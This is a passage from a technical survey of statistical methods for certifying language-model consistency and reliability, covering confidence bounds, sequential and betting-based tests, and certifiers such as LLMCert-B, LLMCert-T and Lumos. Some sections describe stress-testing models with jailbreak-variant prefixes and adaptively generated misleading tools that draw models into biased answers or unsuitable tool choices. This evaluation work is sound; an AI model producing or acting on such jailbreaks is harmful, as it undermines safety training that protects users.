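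For 2 disagreements in 200, the margin is $\sqrt{2.996/400} \approx 0.087$ and the upper bound is about 9.7%, three times the Clopper-Pearson figure. The bound is looser because the factor $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ allows for a variance of 1/4, the largest that a variable between 0 and 1 can have. A yes/no variable has that variance only when $p = 0.5$. At $p = 0.03$ the variance is $0.03 \times 0.97 \approx 0.029$, so the observed rate varies much less than the inequality allows for. If the true rate were 9.7%, the chance of seeing two or fewer disagreements would be about 4 in 10 million, far below the 5 in 100 that the tester was willing to accept.

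Hoeffding's bound is close to the exact binomial bound when the disagreement rate is near one half. With 100 disagreements in 200 variants, the exact bound is about 56% and Hoeffding's is about 59%. But consistency certificates are usually about low rates, where Hoeffding's bound performs worst. Even with no disagreements, certifying a rate of at most 5% takes 600 variants with Hoeffding's bound and 59 with the exact bound. Certifying 1% takes 14,979 and 299, respectively.

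Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, used the Clopper-Pearson and Hoeffding bounds to decide when to accept a model's answer. Their method accepts answers whose uncertainty score is below a threshold, chosen so that an upper bound on the error rate among accepted answers stays within a target. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average error rate was just below the target with Clopper-Pearson and further below it with Hoeffding. On one collection of questions, the Hoeffding version nevertheless scored higher for the share of correct answers it accepted. This is probably because the scoring rule gave a trial zero whenever the error rate on the test half exceeded the target, which is less likely with a looser bound.

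### Graded similarity scores

Clopper-Pearson requires yes/no outcomes. A judge may instead return a graded score, such as a dissimilarity of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum of such scores does not follow a binomial distribution. Hoeffding's inequality still applies because it assumes only that the scores are independent and bounded.

If the scores vary little, an empirical Bernstein bound can be much tighter, because it uses their observed standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ instead of the worst case. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, give it as

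$$u = \bar{x} + \hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average score. Suppose that 1,000 variants have an average dissimilarity of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's bound on the true average is 0.239 and the empirical Bernstein bound is 0.213.

The last term of the formula accounts for having to estimate the variance. It stays the same however little the scores vary, so in small samples it can outweigh the benefit of using the variance. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) calculates that at 90% confidence and with fewer than 35 draws, the empirical Bernstein bound is always looser than Hoeffding's. (Kotte used a slightly wider, two-sided form of Hoeffding's bound.) Kotte also tried to certify error targets on 716 combinations of model, dataset and other settings.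 At strict targets, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of them, empirical Bernstein 72, and a newer bound based on a betting scheme 80. The totals are low mostly because the models' error rates were above the targets.

The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound also inverts a test, but it replaces the exact binomial probability with an upper limit that also holds for graded scores. This is the smaller of two limits on the probability of an average as low as the one observed. One is a sharper version of Hoeffding's inequality that takes the candidate rate into account. The other, Bentkus's limit, is $e \approx 2.718$ times the corresponding binomial probability, with the total score rounded up to a whole number. For the 1,000 graded scores above, this gives a bound of 0.228. The Hoeffding-Bentkus bound is never looser than Hoeffding's simple bound, but it ignores the observed spread of the scores, so the empirical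 Bernstein bound is tighter here.

For yes/no outcomes, the factor $e$ loosens the bound unnecessarily, because the binomial probability is already exact. Bates and colleagues say testers should always use the exact binomial bound in that case. In their simulations with graded losses, a betting-based bound by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas was the tightest, and they recommend it for graded scores.

Average dissimilarity and the inconsistency rate measure different things. An average dissimilarity of 0.05 could mean that every answer differs slightly, or that one answer in 20 is completely different and the rest are identical. A tester who cares about the second possibility can set a cut-off in advance, count every score beyond it as a disagreement, and use Clopper-Pearson. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) does this with scores from an image or graph classifier's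 randomised inputs. In one simulation, which replaced those scores with draws from a normal distribution, Clopper-Pearson with 100 draws had a smaller error at high cut-offs than Bernstein's bound on the average with 250.

### The dispute over conservative intervals

Many evaluations of language models use neither of these families of bounds. They rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. For yes/no outcomes, this gives the one-sided 95% upper bound

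$$u = \hat{p} + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}},$$

and a two-sided version known as the Wald interval. If the tester sees no disagreements, $\hat{p}$ is 0, the square root is 0, and the bound is 0 as well. A tester who took this at face value would certify perfect consistency after a single variant.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true success rate. They drew true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each, simulated 200 tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

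The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all rates, but certificates mostly concern rates near 0, where the shortfall can be much larger. At a true rate of 0.1%, a test of 100 variants produces no disagreements 90% of the time. The interval then shrinks to the single point 0, so it can contain the true rate at most 10% of the time. *MCPA* (2019), which estimates properties of computer programs by sampling, reports the same figure of 10% in its own experiments with small rates. The problem was well known before language models. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) called the interval's behaviour chaotic and the textbook rules for using it safely misleading.

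Bowyer and colleagues, however, consider Clopper-Pearson too conservative and prefer two other replacements. The Wilson interval also uses a bell curve, but calculates the spread from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, so it does not shrink to zero width when the observed rate is 0. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution over possible rates, usually uniform, and updates it with the data. In their simulations, both intervals came close to the nominal confidence level on average, even in small tests.

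For 2 disagreements in 200, the one-sided 95% upper bounds compare as follows:

| Method | Upper bound | Valid at every true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 2.2% | no |
| Wilson | 3.0% | no |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 3.1% | no |
| Clopper-Pearson | 3.1% | yes |
| Hoeffding-Bentkus | 3.8% | yes |
| Empirical Bernstein | 7.2% | yes |
| Hoeffding | 9.7% | yes |

The disagreement matters little in practice for an upper bound on a low rate. The Bayesian bound with a uniform prior equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for a test with one more consistent variant. Wilson's method gives a 5% bound after 52 consistent variants, compared with 59 for Clopper-Pearson. Two-sided intervals differ more. Thulin shows that the Clopper-Pearson interval is wider than Wilson's by about $1/n$ on average, or half a percentage point with 200 variants.

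The choice depends on what the interval is for. Researchers who publish many error bars may reasonably want the shortest intervals that are right 95% of the time on average. A certificate concerns one model with one unknown rate, and an interval that is right 95% of the time on average across rates can be right less often at that one. Wilson's test uses 52 variants, seven fewer than Clopper-Pearson, but a model with a true rate of 5% would pass it 6.9% of the time, so the stated confidence of 95% would be wrong. Of the methods that Garthwaite and colleagues compare, only Clopper-Pearson meets the strict definition of a confidence interval. *Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) favours Wilson for most purposes but calls Clopper-Pearson the correct choice when being conservative is essential. Thulin notes that some regulators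 require exact intervals for this reason.

### The guarantee and how testers lose it

Suppose the tester fixes the variant distribution, the target model and its settings, the judge, the reference answer, $n$ and $\delta$ before the test, and then draws $n$ i.i.d. variants. Whatever the true inconsistency rate $p$ is, the Clopper-Pearson bound is at least $p$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. This guarantee requires no assumptions about how the model works, but it depends on the tester following the plan.

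Dependent draws are the most serious threat because they can't be detected from the final count. Suppose a generator writes 20 independent paraphrases and makes ten copies of each, with changes so trivial that the model answers all ten alike. If all 200 answers agree, the formula gives a bound of 1.5%, but the test contains only 20 independent draws, which support a bound of 13.9%. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a milder form of this dependence, with questions in related groups. In small tests, every method that assumed independence, including Clopper-Pearson, fell short of its nominal confidence.

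If failed queries are discarded, the bound can cover only variants for which the model returns a usable answer, just as filtering variants limits the bound to those that pass the filter. Suppose that 10 of 200 queries time out or return nothing usable, and that 2 of the remaining 190 answers disagree. The formula then gives a bound of 3.3%, but the variants that cause timeouts may be the same long or strange ones that change answers. A tester who wants to cover all variants should count the failures as disagreements, which gives 12 in 200 and a bound of 9.5%. Resending the same variant is harmless if an unrelated network fault caused the failure.

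The bound is also valid only if the tester chooses $n$ before seeing results. A 5% bound at 95% confidence takes 59 variants with no disagreements, 93 with one, or 124 with two, and any one of these tests is valid if planned in advance. But suppose the tester starts with 59 variants, extends to 93 if that test fails, and extends to 124 if the second fails too. A model with a disagreement rate of exactly 5% passes at the first stage 4.8% of the time, by the second 7.5% of the time, and by the third 9.3% of the time, which is too often for a certificate that states 95% confidence. Starting again with fresh variants after a failed test is worse, since the same model passes at least one of three 59-variant tests about 14% of the time. A tester who wants several chances can divide $\delta$ among them in advance or use a sequential test, which allows early stopping.

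## Published certifiers and what they measured

A group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has built several language model certifiers based on the Clopper-Pearson bound. One of them, LLMCert-B, compares a model's answers with each other. The others count correct answers or suitable choices, which can give very different results for the same model. All of them report the probability of a good outcome, so a lower bound of 0.93 corresponds to an upper bound of 7% on the failure rate.

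### Paired prompts with a shared prefix

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LLMCert-B, which tests whether a model treats demographic groups differently. The test starts from prompts that differ only in a demographic term, such as two requests to finish the same sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman.

To certify a model on one such pair of prompts, the program draws a random prefix, puts it in front of both prompts and sends each to the model separately. A bias detector then labels the pair of answers biased or unbiased. The program repeats this with 50 independent prefixes and converts the number of unbiased pairs into a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval at 95% confidence. The two answers in a pair are not independent, since they share a prefix, but the interval is still valid because each pair counts as one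 draw and gets a new prefix.

The team used three prefix distributions. Random prefixes are strings of 100 tokens from the model's vocabulary. Jailbreak mixtures are random variations on known jailbreaks, which are texts people have written to get around a model's safety training. "Soft" prefixes add noise to a model's numerical representation of a jailbreak, so testers can use them only on open models.

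The prompts came from two collections. BOLD, a set of sentence openings for studying bias, supplied 250 pairs about men and women in various professions. Decoding Trust supplied 48 stereotypes, each applied to black people and to white people. The table gives a selection of the average lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unbiased result:

| Model and prompts | Random prefixes | Jailbreak mixture | Soft prefixes |
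|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, BOLD | 0.92 to 1.0 | 0.22 to 0.42 | 0.30 to 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5, BOLD | 0.92 to 1.0 | 0.44 to 0.67 | – |
| GPT-4, BOLD | 0.92 to 1.0 | 0.80 to 0.96 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BOLD | 0.93 to 1.0 | 0.92 to 1.0 | – |
| Mistral 7B, Decoding Trust | 0.91 to 1.0 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.46 to 0.73 |
| Vicuna 13B, Decoding Trust | 0.71 to 0.92 | 0.92 to 1.0 | 0.51 to 0.78 |

The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. Each entry averages the bounds from 250 or 48 certificates and is not itself a 95% interval.

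The GPT-4 row shows the benefit of sampling from a distribution. GPT-4 gave unbiased results 99.9% of the time with one fixed jailbreak in front of the BOLD prompts, but random variations on that jailbreak exposed a weakness.

It is less clear how much of the measured bias is disagreement between answers. The BOLD detector scores how negatively each answer describes its subject and labels a pair biased if the two scores are far apart. It also flags a pair if either answer scores above a threshold, so if a jailbreak makes a model equally insulting about men and women, the pair can count as biased even though the answers agree. This detector matched human judgement on 76% of pairs. The Decoding Trust detector looks for phrases such as "I agree" and reports bias only if the model agrees with the stereotype for one group and not the other, so a model that endorses every stereotype for both groups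 would pass. Such uniform agreement could explain why Vicuna 13B scored higher under jailbreak mixtures than under random tokens.

A refusal also counts as a pass. Chaudhary and colleagues note that several of the high scores, including GPT-4's on Decoding Trust, came partly from refusals.

The experiments also lack a control for random decoding. The models ran at temperature 1, so two answers about a man could also differ in tone. The published baselines use the same male and female pairs, either without a prefix or with the fixed jailbreak. Pairing two prompts with the same gender and the same random prefix would show how often the detector reports bias when the demographic term has not changed.

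The team also added Asian people as a third group to the Decoding Trust prompts. Mistral's average bounds under soft prefixes fell from 0.46–0.73 to 0.20–0.46, and the team suggests that the detector finds bias more readily among three answers. If each answer either agrees with the stereotype or does not, then among three answers either none of the three pairs differ or exactly two do. The chance of a mixed result is therefore 1.5 times the average disagreement rate for a pair. Mistral's bias rate with two groups was between 27% and 54%, which would become 40% to 81% with three. The reported range of 54% to 80% falls within this range, so the drop could have happened without the model being any more biased.

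### The limit set by 50 samples

Many of LLMCert-B's results are close to 0.93 to 1.0, and this number comes mostly from the sample size. If all 50 pairs are unbiased, the lower end $L$ of the two-sided interval satisfies $L^{50} = 0.025$, which gives

$$L = 0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.929.$$

With 50 draws, the lower bound cannot exceed about 0.929, however fair the model is. One biased pair lowers it to 0.894. Of the 46 average lower bounds the team reports, 28 are 0.92 or 0.93. An average rounds to 0.93 only if the model had a perfect score on at least 89% of the prompt pairs.

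The data behind the 0.93 are consistent with a bias rate of 7% but also with a rate of zero, and 50 draws are too few to tell which is closer to the truth. A model that is biased for 1% of prefixes would get a perfect score about 60% of the time, and its certificate would then be the same as that of a model that is never biased.

Chaudhary and colleagues chose 50 samples because the average bounds for Mistral 7B changed little with more. That number is reasonable for telling a rate of 30% from one of 90%. For a model that is never biased, however, going from 50 samples to 500 would raise the lower bound from 0.929 to 0.993, reducing the bias rate the certificate allows from 7.1% to 0.7%. A lower bound of 0.99 requires 368 samples, all unbiased. At the reported one to two minutes per 50-sample certificate, this would take about 7 to 15 minutes for each prompt pair. With a one-sided bound,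 50 unbiased samples would give 0.942 instead of 0.929.

### Correct answers among distracting passages

In *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026) certify how often a model answers correctly. The figures below come from their preprint, *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (2024).

The questions come from a knowledge graph, which is a database of entities and the relations between them. The program follows a random path through the graph from a fixed starting entity and asks the model to name the entity at the end. It chooses randomly among synonyms for the entities and relations, supplies a passage about each entity on the path, and lists several possible answers. A harder version shuffles the passages and adds distractor text about entities off the path that are connected to it by the same kind of relation. In the paper's illustration,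 a question starting from paracetamol overdose comes with a distracting passage about vomiting.

Each certificate uses 250 random prompts at 95% confidence. The team issued certificates for 50 starting points in Wikidata5m, a general knowledge graph based on Wikipedia, and nine in the medical graph PrimeKG. These are some of the average bounds on the probability of a correct answer:

| Model | Wikidata5m, plain | Wikidata5m, distractors | PrimeKG, plain | PrimeKG, distractors |
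|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.64 to 0.75 | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.33 to 0.45 | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Llama 11B | 0.50 to 0.63 | 0.33 to 0.45 | 0.91 to 0.97 | 0.84 to 0.92 |

With 250 draws the highest possible lower bound is 0.985, so the best results on plain PrimeKG questions are again close to the limit.

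Every model has lower values in the distractor columns, which Chaudhary and colleagues attribute to noise in the prompts. But the harder version also changes the answer options, because the program picks the distracting entities first when it chooses wrong answers. Some of the drop may therefore come from more tempting options instead of the extra text. The team also reports that Llama 11B does better than Phi-3 14B on PrimeKG with distractors, the reverse of their order on a fixed set of questions. Their intervals overlap slightly, so the averages narrowly miss the team's standard for ranking models, which requires one model's lower bound to be above the other's upper bound.

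This certifier has no base prompt. Two draws usually contain different questions with different correct answers, so checking whether the model's answers agree would make no sense. A high score still implies some consistency. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $c$, and the tester draws a random question and prepares two independent versions of it, with different synonyms and passage orders. The model gets both right with probability at least $c^2$, because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. A certified $c$ of 0.92 therefore guarantees that the two answers agree at least 84.6% of the time.

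A low score implies little about consistency. At $c = 0.62$ the guaranteed agreement is 38%, but actual agreement could be 100% if the model gives the same answer to every version of each question.

### Tool selection over ten rounds

Language models that act as agents often must choose among many external tools, such as a calendar or a booking service. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, by Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), describes LLMCert-T, which certifies how often a model chooses a suitable tool. A search program picks ten candidates from a pool of about 300 tools, and the model under test selects one from their names and descriptions.

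A second language model writes five misleading tools and adds them to the pool. After seeing which tool the first model selected, it writes five replacements for the next round. Each trial consists of a new user request and ten rounds, and it succeeds only if the first model selects a suitable tool in every round. The rounds within a trial depend on each other, but each trial starts anew, so the trial outcomes are i.i.d. and Clopper-Pearson applies.

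Yeon and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each type of misleading tool and report one-sided 95% upper bounds on the probability of success. For Llama 3.1 8B, the bound was 0.20 both when the added tools had no real function but carried labels such as "official" and when near-copies of suitable tools crowded the pool. It was 0.65 for tools that requested excessive permissions, 0.73 for tools with descriptions meant to provoke a refusal, and 0.75 for tools that served a related but different task.

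These are upper bounds on the success rate, whereas a consistency certificate gives a lower bound on consistency. An upper bound of 0.20 means that at least 80% of trials contain an unsuitable choice, which is evidence that the system is unreliable. An upper bound of 0.75 does not show that the system succeeds even half of the time.

Yeon and colleagues compare the bounds with misleading tools to performance on the original pool, where the four models they tested had lower bounds of 0.69 to 0.75. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the misleading tools, because the original-pool figures cover a single choice, while the bounds with misleading tools require ten suitable choices in a row. With one round of "official" tools, the upper bound was 0.50, which is a fairer comparison and still a large drop.

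They also conclude that most of the gap comes from adapting the tools to the model's previous choices, but their figures only partly support this. For the "official" tools, the upper bound fell from 0.81 with no added tools to 0.37 after ten rounds without adaptation, and to 0.20 with it. For the near-copies, it fell to 0.24 without adaptation and 0.20 with it. Most of the drop in both cases therefore occurred without feedback from the model.

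A search program that always included a suitable tool among the ten candidates raised the bound for the "official" tools only to 0.43. The model often chose another tool even when a suitable one was available.

A trial can succeed even if the model's choices are inconsistent. Several tools may suit one request, and a model that switches between them from round to round still passes. Under the definitions of disagreement used to measure consistency, every switch would count against it.

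### Lumos: certificates written as sampling programs

Each of these certifiers needed its own code for drawing prompts. In *Lumos* (2025), Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues introduced a programming language in which a tester can describe any of them in a few lines. A Lumos program states the permitted chance of error, the number of samples and the statistical method, followed by instructions for producing a single result. In simplified form, the program for LLMCert-B is:

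```
estimateProb 0.05 1000 "Clopper-Pearson":
    prefix  := a random prefix
    answer1 := model(prefix + prompt about a male engineer)
    answer2 := model(prefix + prompt about a female engineer)
toEstimate(judge(answer1, answer2) = unbiased)
```

Lumos runs the indented lines 1,000 times from the same starting state, with fresh random numbers each time. Each run gives one yes/no result, and the method named in the first line converts the results into bounds. Steps within a run can depend on each other, as the two answers do here. In the Lumos version of an earlier certifier for harmful conversations, each run is a three-turn conversation in which the model's replies become part of later prompts.

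The relational case needs no special treatment, because the program compares the two answers before it records anything. The position of the sampling line matters because drawing a second prefix for the second prompt would certify a different quantity, one that does not depend on whether the same prefixes change both answers. To certify disagreement between two random variants of one question, a tester would use that question in both prompts and draw a separate insertion for each.

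The random prompts come from a graph that the tester supplies. In a medical example, the program samples a drug, then a disease that the drug treats and another for which it is dangerous. If the program draws metoprolol, hypertension and asthma, it fills in a template to ask which drug treats hypertension but is unsuitable for people with asthma. The tester sets the weight of each item in the program, so others can check the variant distribution there.

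Lumos guarantees i.i.d. results only if the outside tools a program calls, such as a paraphrasing model or a judge, keep no state between runs and do not change during the test. The language cannot detect violations of either condition, so the tester has to prevent them.

Chaudhary and colleagues used Lumos to write new certificates for models that answer questions about images of roads. They tested two older open models, Qwen2-VL 7B and LLaVA 1.5 7B, with 200 simulated scenes per certificate. When asked whether a right turn was possible on a clear road, Qwen2-VL correctly said yes in 83.2% of scenes in clear weather (95% interval 78–88%) and 6% in heavy rain (3–10%). Its error in rain was to refuse a turn the car could have made, although the paper calls this result unsafe. LLaVA's failures were more dangerous. When asked in clear weather whether the car needed to stop, it answered correctly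 only 19% to 30% of the time, and in one scene it advised driving on towards a visible barrier.

The right-turn results also show that a model can be consistent and still be wrong. If every answer amounts to a yes or a no, Qwen2-VL gives different answers to two random scenes about 28% of the time in clear weather ($2 \times 0.832 \times 0.168$) and about 11% of the time in heavy rain ($2 \times 0.06 \times 0.94$). A consistency certificate would therefore make Qwen2-VL look more reliable in heavy rain, where it was nearly always wrong.

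A Lumos program can return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes/no result and use an empirical Bernstein bound. The team did this when it combined Lumos with Beaver, a verifier that calculates guaranteed limits on a model's behaviour for a single prompt. The team also asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write Lumos programs from plain English descriptions. It wrote correct programs for all six specifications in the paper, after the team had revised some of the descriptions up to three times. These programs were about half as long as the model's Python versions, which makes it easier for a person to check that the code samples from the intended distribution.

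## Sequential tests that stop when the evidence suffices

The published certifiers all fix the number of draws before the test begins, although the outcome is often clear much earlier. A test of 200 variants can certify a disagreement rate of 5% only if at most four disagree. If three of the first ten disagree, the model will almost certainly fail, and the other 190 queries waste money.

Recalculating the Clopper-Pearson bound after every variant and stopping as soon as it drops below 5% invalidates the stated confidence level. Statisticians call this optional stopping. If a failed test is extended from 59 variants to 93 and then 124, a model with a true rate of exactly 5% has a 9.3% chance of passing. Further chances at 153, 181 and 208 variants raise this to 12.6%, and without a limit on the number of variants the model is certain to pass eventually. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026)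 state more generally in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who keeps checking a fixed-sample test will reject a true hypothesis with probability one.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, lets the tester decide after every draw and still controls the error. The tester names an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one, here 1% and 5%, and a permitted chance of error for each, here 5%. After each variant, the tester calculates how much more probable the results so far would be at a rate of 5% than at a rate of 1%. On a logarithmic scale, each result adds a fixed amount to this ratio:

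$$\text{consistent: } \ln\frac{0.95}{0.99} \approx -0.041, \qquad \text{disagreement: } \ln\frac{0.05}{0.01} \approx +1.61.$$

The model passes when the total falls to $\ln(0.05/0.95) \approx -2.94$ and fails when it rises to $+2.94$. The tester draws another variant while the total is between these limits.

If every variant is consistent, the model passes after 72 variants. One disagreement offsets the evidence from about 39 consistent variants, so a model with a single disagreement passes after 112. The test stops and the model fails if two disagreements occur among the first eight variants.

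On average, the test takes about 110 variants if the true rate is 1% and about 80 if it is 5%. A fixed-sample test with the same permitted errors takes 181. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer variants on average at either rate. A rate between the two is harder to judge. At 2.5%, the total does not tend to move in either direction, and the model has a roughly even chance of passing.

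Wald's limits are approximate, so the chance of passing a model with a rate of 5% could be as high as 5.3%. Lowering the passing limit to $\ln(1/20) \approx -3.00$ keeps this chance to at most 5% and requires 73 consistent variants instead of 72.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's test to check whether an update has made an AI agent worse. In one example, the test must distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the decline. Bhardwaj gives 109 trials for a fixed-sample test, compared with an expected 52 for Wald's test if the agent is still at 90% and 34 if it has dropped to 80%. The last figure is too low, because the paper's own formulas give about 54 trials in both cases, which is about half the fixed-sample number. A passing verdict here also has a 10% chance of error, so a certificate based on it could have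 only 90% confidence.

### Testing by betting

Wald's test requires the tester to name two rates and ends with a choice between them. A more flexible family of methods treats the test as a series of bets. To test the hypothesis that the inconsistency rate is at least 5%, the tester starts with a notional wealth of 1 and bets before each variant that the answer will be consistent. The odds make each bet fair if the rate is exactly 5%, so if wealth grows large, that is evidence that the rate is lower.

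One cautious bet multiplies wealth by 1.026 after a consistent variant and by 0.5 after a disagreement. At a disagreement rate of 5%, the expected multiplier is $0.95 \times 1.026 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 1$, before rounding. At any higher rate it is below 1, so the tester expects to lose money if the hypothesis is true. The tester rejects the hypothesis once wealth reaches 20, which takes 116 variants if all are consistent.

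The largest possible bet stakes all the wealth on every variant, multiplying it by $1/0.95 \approx 1.053$ after a consistent variant and by 0 after a disagreement. Wealth reaches 20 after 59 consistent variants, the same number that a fixed-sample test needs when there are no disagreements, but a single disagreement before then ends the test without a certificate.

Each of these bets is a likelihood ratio like Wald's, turned upside down. The cautious one compares a rate of 2.5% with one of 5%, since $0.025/0.05 = 0.5$ and $0.975/0.95 \approx 1.026$. The boldest compares a rate of 0% with one of 5%. Wald's own ratio of 1% to 5% lies between them. The last three columns of the table give the number of variants needed to certify a rate below 5%, depending on how many of them disagree:

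| | Multiplier if consistent | Multiplier if not | No disagreement | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious bet (2.5%) | 1.026 | 0.5 | 116 | 144 | 171 |
| Wald's ratio (1%) | 1.042 | 0.2 | 73 | 113 | 153 |
| Boldest bet (0%) | 1.053 | 0 | 59 | never | never |
| Fixed sample | – | – | 59 | 93 | 124 |

A fixed-sample tester must choose one of the last three columns in advance, while a tester who uses either of the first two bets can decide when to stop as results arrive. The cautious bet overtakes Wald's ratio only at four disagreements, so it suits models whose true disagreement rate is not far below 5%.

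The tester can also divide the starting wealth among several bets, because the average of several fair games is also fair. With half on the boldest bet and half on the cautious one, the model passes after 69 variants without a disagreement. An early disagreement reduces the half on the boldest bet to zero, but the other half can still reach 20 by itself, after 170 variants in total. The tester can also adjust the bet as results come in, as long as each bet depends only on earlier results.

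Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, used the boldest bet with paraphrases written by language models to test whether fine-tuning had made a model worse at questions outside its training task. A paraphrase counted as a failure if the model's probability of the correct answer had dropped by more than a set amount. For each question, they first searched 100 paraphrases for a failure. If they found none, they tested up to 100 fresh paraphrases from each of two generators. As long as no paraphrase fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is the same as the ordinary fixed-sample bound, 3.0% after 100 paraphrases at 95% confidence, but the tester may recalculate it after every paraphrase. The first failure makes the bound useless, so the tester cannot continue to 93 or 124 paraphrases in the hope of a better result,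 as they could with the optional stopping described earlier.

### Ville's inequality and confidence sequences

The threshold of 20 comes from an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. If a betting process starts at 1, never goes negative and never has a positive expected gain, then for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1

$$\Pr(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\delta) \le \delta.$$

To see why, suppose the bettor stops as soon as wealth reaches 20. No stopping rule can raise the expected wealth in such a game above its starting value of 1. If wealth reached 20 with probability above 5%, the expected wealth would exceed $0.05 \times 20 = 1$, a contradiction. The inequality covers the whole run, so the tester may check the wealth after every variant and stop for any reason, including running out of budget.

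Wealth in such a game is an e-process, a non-negative running measure of evidence whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Ville's bound holds for every e-process.

A tester can turn these tests into a running upper bound by testing every candidate rate $q$ at the same time instead of only 5%. Suppose that $k$ of the first $t$ variants disagree. With a bet based on a fixed lower rate $r$, such as 1%, the wealth against the candidate $q$ is

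$$W_t(q) = \left(\frac{1-r}{1-q}\right)^{t-k}\left(\frac{r}{q}\right)^{k} \qquad \text{for } q > r.$$

The tester keeps every candidate rate with a wealth below 20, and the largest remaining candidate is the upper bound. A bound can be false only if the wealth against the true rate has reached 20, and the probability that this ever happens during the test is at most 5%. The bounds after 10, 50 and 200 variants are therefore all correct together with 95% confidence, and such a series of bounds is called a confidence sequence.

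For 2 disagreements in 200 variants, this formula with $r = 1\%$ gives an upper bound of 3.8%, compared with 3.1% for Clopper-Pearson. Being allowed to stop at any time therefore adds 0.7 percentage points to the bound. The increase is this small because $r$ happens to match the observed rate; with $r = 2.5\%$, the bound is 4.5%. The bound can also never fall below a fixed $r$, which is another reason to spread the wealth over several bets.

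Even when a test can be stopped at any time, its results no longer describe the original variant distribution if the tester writes new variants to provoke more of the failures seen so far. Zhou and colleagues developed e-processes for this kind of adaptive search and sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. However, their hypotheses concern groups of inputs rather than an overall inconsistency rate. One is that no sizeable group has a success rate below a target, and the other is that the tester's search strategy will eventually find such a group. They point out that results from arbitrary sampling cannot be used to test a model's average performance, and an inconsistency rate is an average of this kind.

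### Fewer labels from surrogate scores

Recent systems are designed to shorten sequential tests by using information that takes fewer resources to obtain. *CELEUS* (2026) estimates a model's error rate on a fixed pool of questions when checking each answer is resource-intensive. A small model first predicts the error on every question as a surrogate score. The program then repeatedly selects a question, obtains its true label, and uses the difference between the label and the prediction to correct the estimate. It is more likely to select questions where the expected difference is large, and it divides each correction by the probability of selecting that question. This division keeps the estimate unbiased, so poor predictions make the test slower but not invalid.

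The table shows the median number of labels needed for a 95% interval that is 5 percentage points wide:

| | SST-2 (sentiment) | MMLU (exam questions) | AG News (topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard betting method | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| CELEUS without surrogates or guided selection | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
| Full CELEUS | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |

The full method saves 54% to 62% of the labels. More than half of that saving remains without the small model, because the reduced version still accounts for drawing questions from a finite pool without repeats. The paper also tested Cer-Eval, an earlier method that uses the same data to group the questions and to calculate the interval. In a simulation designed to expose the problem with this reuse, Cer-Eval's intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, although the nominal rate was 5%. CELEUS's intervals missed it 2.1% of the time.

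For a consistency certificate, a tester could write a pool of variants, collect the target model's answers, use a small model to predict which answers disagree, and pay human judges to check only some of them. This would reduce the number of human judgments but not the number of queries, because *CELEUS* uses the target model's outputs on the entire pool to select questions. The pool would also have to be large, because *CELEUS* adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality to extend the result from the pool to the distribution it was drawn from. With 1,000 variants, that margin is 4.7 percentage points, nearly all of a 5% bound.

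*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses the records of earlier models to predict a new model's answers, and uses those predictions to choose which questions to ask. In simulations, confidence sequences based on likelihood ratios usually needed fewer questions than those based on betting when the true probability of a correct answer was known for every question, but the betting ones worked better when the predictions were inaccurate. No rule for choosing questions was best in every setting, and choosing them uniformly at random was often competitive. This is encouraging for consistency tests, where the simplest design is to draw at random from the variant distribution.

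### Certifying the most common answer

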